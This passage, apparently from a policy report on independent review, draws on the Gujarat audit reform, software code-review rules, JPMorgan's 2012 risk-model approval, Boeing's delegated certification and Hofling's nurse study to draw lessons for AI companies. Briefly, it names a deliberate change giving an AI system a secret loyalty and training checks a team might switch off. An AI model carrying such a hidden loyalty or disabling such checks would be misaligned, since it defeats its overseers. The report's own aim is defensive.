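They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors receive more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the difference or hand some of it back to the plant. If engineers check readings but the plant still chooses its auditor, lenient auditors still get repeat business. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking readings.

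For an AI company, random assignment is the easiest part to copy, since a program can pick the reviewer. Separate pay is much harder when one employer pays both the author and the reviewer. For re-measurement, someone outside the reporting line could reread a random fifth of approved changes. The results would be easier to dispute than pollution readings, because two competent people can disagree about whether 4,000 tax conversations favour a particular product.

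The Gujarat regulator kept the reform. In 2012 it approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and in January 2015 it introduced them, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment, but leave the fees, and how auditors receive them, to later guidelines. Two other clauses still refer to audits that the company itself assigns. A company that can choose or pay its auditor directly would keep much of the influence that the Gujarat trial removed.

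### How software teams choose reviewers

Software teams choose reviewers in four main ways, and often combine them.

| Method | How it works | How someone can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's choice | The author asks any colleague with approval rights | The author asks the least careful colleague, or keeps asking |
| Manager's choice | A manager or team lead assigns each change | The manager gives a favoured change to an obliging reviewer |
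| Code ownership | A file lists who must approve changes to each part of the code | The owners are often the author's own teammates, and someone can edit the list |
| Rotation | A tool picks the next person in turn, or one at random | The author withdraws the change and resubmits it to get someone else |

Letting authors choose their reviewers is closest to the old system in Gujarat. Authors don't pay their reviewers, but reviewers want their own later changes approved quickly, and authors may stop sending requests to a reviewer known for being difficult.

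Suppose ten people are allowed to approve a change, and each would independently pass a particular bad change with probability 0.2. If a tool assigns one of them and that person's answer is final, the change passes 20% of the time. If the author can ask all ten in turn, only one needs to agree. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the change passes about 89% of the time. If the author can ask only three people, it passes about 49% of the time.

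The 89% assumes that the ten reviewers decide independently. If two in five bad changes are subtle, and each reviewer passes half of the subtle ones and none of the rest, each reviewer still passes 20% of bad changes overall. But an author who asks all ten then gets only about 40% of bad changes through. Shared blind spots weaken a rule that requires two reviewers to agree, but they help the company when an author can keep asking, because a change that one reviewer has refused is likely to be refused by others.

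The calculation also assumes that refusals are not recorded. Review tools can record a formal refusal and show it to the next reviewer, who then has a reason to check the change more carefully. An author can avoid a recorded refusal by asking colleagues informally first and sending the formal request only to someone who has already said yes. Assigning the reviewer before the author asks around, and keeping that reviewer if the author resubmits the change, prevents most of this.

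If all ten would obey the same manager, a tool that picks among them at random merely decides who receives the order.

### What the standards require of the second person

Three widely used security standards have rules about a second person, and none of these rules requires a different reporting line.

SLSA is a framework for protecting software from tampering between its author and its users. In April 2025, its maintainers were working on a new top level for source code, based on two-party review (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Source* now requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, the version of the code that the organisation has chosen to guard. A trusted person is anyone the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes, and the organisation can be a single team. An author and a teammate therefore qualify, even if the author chose the teammate.

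SLSA is stricter about what the reviewers approve. They must approve the final version, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The stated aim is to make the code more likely to reflect "the intent of the organization". That makes sense against a rogue employee, but a change the chief executive ordered may well count as the organisation's intent.

The second standard, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve certain sensitive commands. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating this duty to reduce collusion. Rotation at least limits how long the same two people work together. NIST also warns about requiring two people where safety depends on an immediate response. A related control, quoted in Center for Threat-Informed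 Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, divides duties among different people or roles so that, for example, those who manage access to a system do not also manage its audit functions.

These rules assume, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states, that two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. This is plausible if the two would have to trust each other with a secret. But when a shared manager gives both of them an instruction, they don't need to collude, and both may be unaware that anything is wrong.

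PCI DSS, the third standard, applies to organisations that handle payment cards. If they review their own software by hand, someone other than the author must examine each change before release. The reviewer must know secure coding, and management must also review and approve the change (WithPCI, *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*). According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer.

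PCI DSS therefore adds a third person, which helps against a careless or dishonest programmer. But that person may manage both of the others. On the car industry's scale of independence, all three standards require little more than level I1, which means review by someone other than the author. Companies are free to go further, but an auditor would have no grounds under these rules to object to a change whose author and reviewer are on the same team.

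### Whether an assigned reviewer knows enough

An assigned reviewer from another department may know too little about the work to judge it. This was less of a problem in Gujarat, because every auditor measured a standard list of pollutants in a standard way. For other kinds of audit, Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who must first learn a client's books might need an assignment longer than a year. A software company could likewise assign a reviewer to one project for a year or two, though the reviewer would then have more time to become friendly with the team.

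Another remedy is to require approval from both an expert and an assigned reviewer. The expert can be a code owner, and the assigned reviewer can come from a rotation that includes other departments. In the example below, a colleague from the author's team misses 20% of bad changes and an assigned outsider misses 30%. Their misses are unrelated, and a determined author asks all ten colleagues.

| Who must approve | Bad changes that pass from an ordinary author | Bad changes that pass from a determined author |
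|---|---|---|
| One colleague of the author's choice | 20% | 89% |
| One assigned outsider | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 6% | 27% |

If the company can have only one reviewer, then with these numbers the outsider lets fewer bad changes through only when more than about one in seven bad changes come from authors who would ask everyone. Most bad changes are probably honest mistakes, so a company that looks only at its average error rate could reasonably prefer the colleague. The outsider is more valuable where a single deliberate change could do great harm, such as one that gives an AI system a secret loyalty.

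The pair does better than either reviewer alone against both kinds of author, but the outsider provides nearly all of the protection against the determined author. Using the pair also takes two people's time, so a company might require both reviewers for new training data and accept one colleague's approval for a corrected spelling.

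## JPMorgan's 2012 change to a risk model

In late 2011, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, asked to replace a risk model. The bank already sent such changes to reviewers in another department, and they approved the new model in January 2012. It halved the unit's measured risk. By the end of 2012, the unit had lost more than $6 billion.

A task force of JPMorgan managers described the approval in a report published in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described it that March in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The task force's own independence was limited, because its members worked for the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, whose conduct was among the things they assessed. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) quotes the task force as calling its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The task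 force did give Dimon some of the blame, for relying too readily on what others told him. The Senate's investigators didn't answer to Dimon, but the London traders and their managers refused to be interviewed, and most of the detail about the model's review comes from the task force.

### The limit and the new model

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The press later nicknamed one of these traders the London Whale because his positions were large.

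Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, usually one day, in all but the worst cases. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty.

The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. In mid-January 2012 the credit portfolio pushed both the CIO and the bank over their limits. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the Senate report, a notice to senior executives on 20 January said the CIO was seeking approval for a better model, which would cut its VaR by 44%, to $57 million, and bring it well within its limits.

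The CIO's front office, which did the trading, wanted the new model because it thought the old one overstated its risk. International capital rules were also changing, so the bank had legitimate reasons to revise its method. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician at the CIO who had never developed a VaR model, built the new one and asked for more support than he got. He reported to the front office, so he answered to the people whose trading the model would restrain.

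For 27 January, the old model put the CIO's VaR at $132 million and the new one at $66 million. The CIO went from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it without selling anything. During the first quarter, the credit portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net notional value, the face value of the contracts after offsetting positions cancel out.

On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to the SEC's later order against the bank. That day the bank also returned to the old model and restated the CIO's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The Senate report put the eventual loss at no less than $6.2 billion.

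### What the reviewers did

The reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, a central department outside the CIO. They did most of their work in the autumn and early winter of 2011, before the limit was breached, and finished it during the breach. On 23 January 2012, the trader Hagan reported to emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought they may have become more willing to overlook problems in how the model ran.

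The reviewers had noticed the main problem. Hagan's model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy figures from one and paste them into the next. The reviewers called this process error-prone and hard to scale up, but they approved the model with an action plan that required the Chief Investment Office to automate the calculation when it introduced the model.

The CIO never automated the process. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking it could do so by the deadline, and that neither they nor the CIO's own risk managers checked afterwards whether it had. The new model went into use anyway. Hagan ran it himself, and people kept changing its formulas and code with few controls.

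The reviewers also asked for only a limited back-test. Back-testing compares a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed, to see whether losses exceed the estimate about as often as they should. In the task force's view, the reviewers did not analyse the back-test results well enough.

One step in the calculation required a pricing program. The old model used a vendor's product that the bank had approved, but the new model used a program that Hagan had written. According to the task force, the reviewers approved the new model without knowing this and without having tested Hagan's program.

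### The spreadsheet error

After JPMorgan abandoned the new model in May, it found a more serious fault in the spreadsheets. To estimate how much the portfolio's value might swing, the model used the relative daily change in the estimated corporate default rate. Hagan meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

Suppose a default rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Dividing the change of 0.2 by the average of the two rates, 2.1, gives the correct relative change of about 9.5%. Dividing by their sum, 4.2, gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halves every relative change it affects. If it affected every instrument in a portfolio, and the portfolio's estimated losses rose in proportion to these changes, the VaR would also be half what it should be.

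The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not determine when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument. Other parts of the calculation would also have offset some of the error's effect. The factor of two in the formula matches the 50% fall in VaR, which suggests that the error caused the fall, but some of the fall may have come from legitimate changes of method.

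The uncertain date of the error also affects how much blame the reviewers deserve. If the error was there in January, a careful test against a separate calculation should have caught it. If someone introduced it in February while editing a formula, no January review could have found it. But the reviewers had already identified hand-edited spreadsheets as a danger, and they let the CIO start using them before it had addressed the problem.

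### Would a refusal have prevented the losses?

*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, published within days of the announcement, quoted some experts who thought VaR played no part in the loss and others who thought it contributed. The new model did not place the trades, and the traders had their own reasons for adding to their positions. But if the reviewers had refused the model, the CIO would still have been over its limit when the temporary increase ran out. It would then have had to shrink the portfolio or ask Dimon and Hogan for another exception, and that request would at least have made them look at the portfolio again.

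They might have granted it. According to the Senate report, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012, and the traders kept adding to the portfolio. In late February another of the bank's risk measures showed a possible one-year loss of about $6.3 billion, close to the final figure. Peter Weiland, a senior risk officer at the CIO, dismissed the numbers as "garbage". A correct VaR would have been one more warning to people who were already ignoring several, but VaR was the measure that the bank published and that its chief executive had just dealt with.

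### Independence, competence and staffing

Formally, the Model Review Group was fairly independent. It would have met at least level I2 on the car industry's scale, since its members were outside the author's team and did not report to his boss. Neither investigation found that the CIO could set the reviewers' pay or dismiss them. The email of 23 January shows that the traders wanted to press the reviewers through Hagan, but it does not show that anyone threatened them. There is also no evidence that Dimon pressured them. But they knew, or could easily have learned, that a refusal would prolong a breach that the chief executive was personally dealing with.

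The failure of independence was much clearer inside the CIO. Hagan built the model, operated it and reported to a trader. After the approval, he was in effect the only person checking the daily figure. The CIO's risk managers should have been a second check, but the task force found that they saw themselves as users of the model and took little part in developing or monitoring it. For years, Weiland had reported mainly to Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer.

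A third group, which checked the traders' valuations of their positions, was also part of the CIO. The SEC found it ineffective. During the first quarter, the traders used prices that hid part of the loss, and the group did not stop them.

Other failures had little to do with who reported to whom. Hagan lacked experience with this type of model. The CIO gave him too little technical help, and few of its risk managers understood the credit portfolio. The reviewers' weak back-test and their ignorance of the pricing program look like failures of skill or care, although haste may have contributed to both. A fully independent reviewer running the same tests would have missed the same faults.

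The missed condition is harder to classify. It could have lapsed without any pressure on the reviewers, because following up was not clearly anyone's job. But an independent reviewer could have refused to let the CIO use the model until the automation was finished. The only downside for the reviewers would have been an argument with traders who were in a hurry.

### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors had issued guidance on exactly this kind of review nine months earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was a joint document with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. This depended on three things:

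- Incentives, which are stronger when reviewers are separate from developers, and when pay and company culture reward them for challenging a model.
- Competence, meaning enough technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the model.
- Influence, meaning the authority, standing and support from senior managers to make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

SR 11-7 called for "a degree of independence" from a model's developers and users. Separate reporting lines were not sufficient, and supervisors were to judge independence by what reviewers did and what resulted. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party examined their work critically. The guidance also warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to model risk and advised banks to forbid or tightly restrict the use of any model with serious known deficiencies until they fixed it.

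Incentives were the Model Review Group's strongest point, because its members had no stake in the trades and did not work for the people who did. They still had reasons to approve quickly, since approval would please colleagues and end an embarrassing breach, while the benefits of a slower review did not become visible until the losses came.

The reviewers' competence was uneven. They recognised the danger in the manual process, which the CIO's risk managers did not, but they failed to test the calculation thoroughly or find out which software it used.

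The review fell furthest short on influence. The reviewers attached a condition but did not make the CIO meet it. They may well have had the power to block the model outright, but they never tried, so we can't tell from this case whether a refusal would have held. At WorldCom, by contrast, employees refused to make false entries, and their managers found someone else to make them.

The reviewers could have cited SR 11-7 as good grounds for holding out, but it could not make them willing to do so. Supervisors did not step in at the time. The Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to question the limit breach or the new model, although JPMorgan had told the agency about both. On 14 January 2013, a year after the approval, JPMorgan Chase accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC to correct the weaknesses at the CIO. The bank's task force and a committee of its board had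 recommended many of the required steps.

### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC issued the same text in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

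The new text keeps effective challenge but now requires reviewers to have "appropriate expertise", "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Incentives no longer appear by name in the definition, though a later passage mentions conflicts of interest where developers and validators have different reporting lines and misaligned incentives.

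| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with technical knowledge; the quality of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
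| Banks chiefly concerned | All those the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank does not comply | The bank should make its policies consistent with supervisors' expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The last row probably shows the largest change. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management, or against breaches of law. But a reviewer at a bank can no longer warn a manager that ignoring the guidance will by itself bring criticism from supervisors.

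The 2011 text also judged independence by results, so the sentence on organisation is a smaller change than it first appears. The JPMorgan case somewhat supports that sentence, because the department with the separate reporting line still did a poor review. But the staff closest to the traders did worse, so the case is weak evidence for placing validators under the people whose models they check.

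Under the 2026 text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need. It should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform those affected, and consider controls such as limits on use. A trading unit in the CIO's position would surely have called its need urgent, but someone would still have to decide whether the need to escape a risk limit justifies early use.

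The agencies' definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but Hagan's VaR model would still count, even in a spreadsheet, because it applied statistical theory. The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they consider both new and quickly changing. They say banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls for these systems. The guidance is the closest thing American finance has to a standard for independent model review, but it does not apply to the generative and agentic AI that companies now sell to banks.

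### What the separate department secured

Because JPMorgan had a review department outside the CIO, it had a written warning about the spreadsheets before the model went into use. The traders could not approve Hagan's work themselves, and a reviewer with no stake in their positions examined it. When the losses mounted, people outside the unit could re-examine the model.

But the department's control ended in practice when it gave its approval. It had not specified which pricing program the CIO could use, it did not see later changes to the formulas, and the approval did not lapse when the CIO failed to automate the calculation. JPMorgan could have made the approval expire on a set date unless the reviewers confirmed that the work was done. Without that confirmation, the CIO would have had to return to the old model and its $95 million limit, or ask for an extension in writing.

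An AI company could do the same when a reviewer approves a training configuration on condition that engineers first add a missing safety test. If the system that starts training jobs checks for the test result, the engineers cannot simply forget the condition. The reviewer also does not have to chase a busy team for the test, something JPMorgan's reviewers did not do. This works only if the team that wants the training run cannot switch off the check.

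## Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

More than 1,000 Boeing employees judge the company's designs and aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. This gives them government authority, whereas JPMorgan's model reviewers had only the bank's. The law requires them to do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing still pays them, and its managers influence their raises, promotions and risk of being laid off.

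### How the FAA delegates its work

Congress has allowed the government to delegate certification work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded delegation to whole organisations through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which Boeing joined in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), written by an expert panel that Congress had called for, describes how Boeing runs its part of the programme.

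Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign a cockpit display. They write up the tests and calculations that they think show it meets the regulations. Another Boeing employee, a member of the company's ODA unit, examines this evidence and may watch the tests. The unit member either finds that the display complies or sends it back. Other unit members inspect parts and aircraft in the factory. When an aircraft is finished, a unit member may issue its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA supervises and audits the unit, and can take back a task it has delegated.

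Companies with delegated authority routinely do more than 90% of the certification work on large-aircraft projects, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

Boeing must give unit members enough authority to do the FAA's work, and must keep interference and conflicting duties from affecting that work. Many members also have an ordinary job at the company, which makes conflicts hard to avoid. A whistleblower named Kucera described an extreme case to the Senate Commerce Committee, in which he had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

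### The 737 MAX and the 2016 survey

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Democratic staff on the House Transportation Committee investigated how Boeing had designed the aircraft and how the FAA had certified it, and reported their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

They found several cases in which unit members had not given the FAA information that could have made the MAX safer. In one, according to Business Jet Traveler, a unit member raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. This does not prove that anyone pressured the unit member to keep quiet.

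A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. More than 520 unit members took part, and 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, meaning pressure to decide for reasons other than the merits. Four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, unit members mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. According to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the inquiry, 29% worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure.

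Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But people can know how to report it and still be afraid to do so.

### Later surveys and their limits

Boeing surveyed its unit members again in 2019. In 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which developed its questions with the FAA.

| Survey | Replies | Had met pressure or interference | Worried about consequences of reporting it |
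|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, by Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019, by Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 people | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022, by Integrity Lab | 71% of about 1,000 people | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The share of employees reporting interference fell sharply between 2019 and 2022, and missing replies in 2022 are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even if all of the roughly 290 people who did not answer that year had faced interference, the overall share would have been 39%, just below the share among those who answered in 2019. However, the 2019 survey had more missing replies, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer it. Aviation Week also cautions that the change of surveyor makes the two results hard to compare. Boeing published only a summary of the 2022 results.

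The surveys depend on what unit members thought had happened to them and were willing to report. Some may have counted a heated but proper technical argument as interference, and the expert panel later heard of such cases. Others may have kept quiet because their employer had commissioned the survey. The 2022 survey appears to have sorted answers by location and job function, which could make someone in a small office easy to identify.

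The surveys also do not show how often pressure changed a decision. They would count a unit member who resisted pressure ten times as having experienced it, but might not count one who approved everything to avoid trouble.

In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, according to a report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, cited in Claims Journal (2020). The Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that unit members were independent enough, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

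### The 2020 law and Boeing's new structure

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bans supervisors at manufacturers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA. The FAA can fine supervisors who do. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening unit members to sway their decisions, and giving them other duties that conflict with their FAA work. The ban resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rule against coercing auditors, except that it protects the company's own employees.

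Under the Act, new unit members have also needed the FAA's approval since January 2022. The FAA can reject candidates it considers unqualified, but Boeing still selects the candidates. The Act also requires the FAA to provide advisers for unit members. Tom Galantowicz, who ran Boeing's ODA programme, told Aviation Week that the agency had given every unit member a named contact.

In 2019 Boeing opened a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA unit from its design engineers and business units. It also grouped unit members with the most certification work under supervisors who had regulatory experience. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members on problems at work.

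The new structure placed the unit in the office of the chief aerospace safety officer, who reported to Boeing's chief engineer. Boeing's other engineers also reported up to the chief engineer, so designers and unit members still shared a manager below the chief executive.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

Over a year, the FAA's panel held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and studied seven employee surveys. It concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and furlough rankings.

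Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments without being asked. The panel thought decisions against the company could still limit a unit member's career.

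Employees doubted that Speak Up reports were anonymous and preferred to take safety concerns to their managers. The panel also learned that managers who handled pay and discipline might have to investigate safety reports from their own reporting chain.

FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Even if a unit member resisted Boeing's managers, managers at the FAA, the agency the member represented, could therefore still overrule them.

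The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its findings do not show how common these problems were. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees beforehand, which may have affected what they said. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms worked, but the company provided none.

The FAA accepted all 53 of its review panel's recommendations in the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the FAA administrator cut this to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing.

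### A dispute that two engineers won

One case shows that a refusal can succeed and still harm the people who make it. The account comes from a press release by their union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA, 2024).

In 2022, two engineers in the unit insisted that Boeing redo an analysis of computer networks on its 777 and 787 aircraft because the FAA had issued new guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The FAA supported the engineers, and after nearly six months of argument Boeing redid the analysis.

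Both engineers received the same negative evaluation at their next performance reviews. According to the union, their manager admitted that he had marked them down at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the dispute. Boeing uses these reviews when deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. One engineer left the company, and the other complained through Speak Up.

Boeing reported the complaint to the FAA, as it had to, but told the engineer that the events did not meet the legal definitions of interference or retaliation. It then closed the case and refused to show the union its report. In April 2024 the union filed a labour complaint to obtain the report.

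If the union's account is right, the FAA's support won the engineers the technical dispute but did not protect their careers. The case also suggests a gap in the law, because a bad review months after a decision is less obvious than a threat beforehand and harder to connect to an attempt to influence that decision.

### Fines for pressure

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on unit members at its 787 factory in South Carolina. Some of the events happened several years earlier.

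In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA was issuing the final certificates for new MAX aircraft itself at the time, so the disputed signature was presumably for an earlier step.

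Only part of the sum relates to this allegation. The FAA also cited hundreds of quality violations at two factories and said Boeing had presented two aircraft for certification that were not airworthy. Some of the violations related to the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing could contest the proposed fines, and the FAA did not mention them when it restored Boeing's certification powers in July 2026.

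Even if Boeing pays in full, the fines will total far less than the price of one 737 MAX. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority in setting them. It announced the fines at least 18 months after the events, long after a manager trying to meet a delivery date would have delivered the aircraft.

### The return of Boeing's powers in 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. Unit members continued their other delegated work. In August 2023 FAA officials tried to return the power to Boeing, but the Inspector General found that they had used no objective criteria. For the 787 they had relied on three inspections, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

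From late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) said its findings on production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continues to inspect and audit production.

A comparison of this kind is better evidence than three inspections, but the FAA's announcement gave no figures. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching the results, so its unit members may have faced less pressure than usual. The trial tested the inspection of finished aircraft, so it is weak evidence about engineers who judge new designs, where an unwelcome decision can cost the company much more. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five, so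 it will review the whole programme again sooner.

### The case for using insiders

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could not do the work itself. View from the Wing puts the agency's certification staff at roughly 400 engineers, compared with at least 40,000 at Boeing. Boeing's engineers also know details of its designs that an outsider might take months to learn.

Certification by government staff doesn't guarantee safety either. FAA inspectors were signing the final certificates for every new 737 MAX when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory. Michigan Public (2025) reported that accident investigators later blamed Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits.

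The network dispute also supports the argument for using insiders. The two engineers understood Boeing's systems well enough to see that the old analysis no longer met the FAA's guidance, a problem that a visiting FAA inspector might have missed.

But the need for Boeing's expertise does not justify letting Boeing's managers control the experts' careers. Unit members could keep working beside the designers while someone outside the business units decided their pay and furlough ranking. This is harder for members who spend most of their time on ordinary Boeing work, because the manager who sees that work has to appraise it. Staff numbers also overstate the available expertise. The panel found that experienced unit members were leaving and Boeing was not replacing them quickly enough.

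### What legal protection adds

The law makes a unit member's refusal harder to bypass than an accountant's was at WorldCom. A Boeing manager cannot lawfully replace a unit member's signature with that of an employee outside the unit. The manager has to change the member's mind, find another member who will agree, or persuade the FAA. The member also has a contact at the FAA, and a supervisor who openly threatens a member risks a personal fine.

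Protection after the decision is much weaker. Suppose an engineer earning $120,000 a year loses a single 3% raise for refusing an approval. The engineer would earn $3,600 a year less for as long as they stayed, and the gap would grow with later percentage raises. The manager could justify withholding the raise with a poor mark for teamwork, and the engineer would have to prove the real reason. Colleagues who heard about it might then become more cautious about refusing, even if the FAA eventually fined the company.

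The FAA could look for retaliation by comparing the reviews, raises and furlough rankings of unit members who had recently refused to approve something with those of similar members who had not. One bad review proves little, but a consistent gap across 1,000 people would be hard for Boeing to explain away. The comparison would not require anyone to complain. An AI company could do the same for its data reviewers, but with only a few dozen of them, it might need several years of records to distinguish retaliation from chance.

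## Experiments on whether the second person objects

Surveys like Boeing's depend on what employees are willing to say about pressure. Experimenters can instead put people in a situation where they ought to object and see whether they do. Researchers have tried this with nurses, students and programmers, and accident investigators have studied the same problem among airline pilots.

A second person may let a bad decision through for at least four reasons:

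- Deference to rank: they notice the problem but do not challenge someone more senior.
- Loyalty to colleagues: they do not want to cost a colleague money or trouble, or they share in the gain.
- Reliance on the other person's care: they check less because they assume that the other person has already checked.
- Fatigue: they are too tired or too busy to notice.

### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

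In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study of 22 hospital nurses. A man the nurse had never met telephoned her ward, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. He promised to sign the order later. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. All but one of the nurses began to follow the order before a researcher stopped them from giving the drug, which was in fact harmless.

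The caller used a script, so every nurse heard much the same order, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A separate control group did not receive the call. Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do, and most said they would refuse. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, presents the difference between nurses' written answers and their real reactions as the point of the study. That difference is also a reason to doubt reviewers who say in a survey that they would stand up to a director.

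Only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high, and deference may explain why they went ahead. The others missed the overdose, but they could still have objected to taking an order by telephone.

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a student revision aid. The two studies differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the change came from knowing the drug and how much from having someone to ask. Both samples were small, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

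Nurses usually report to senior nurses, not to doctors, so Hofling's nurses had something like a separate reporting line. Nearly all of them still began to obey the doctor. A complaint from him could have hurt them, but he was a stranger, and they were probably responding mainly to his profession. At an AI company, a reviewer in another department could likewise defer to a famous researcher who submitted a change.

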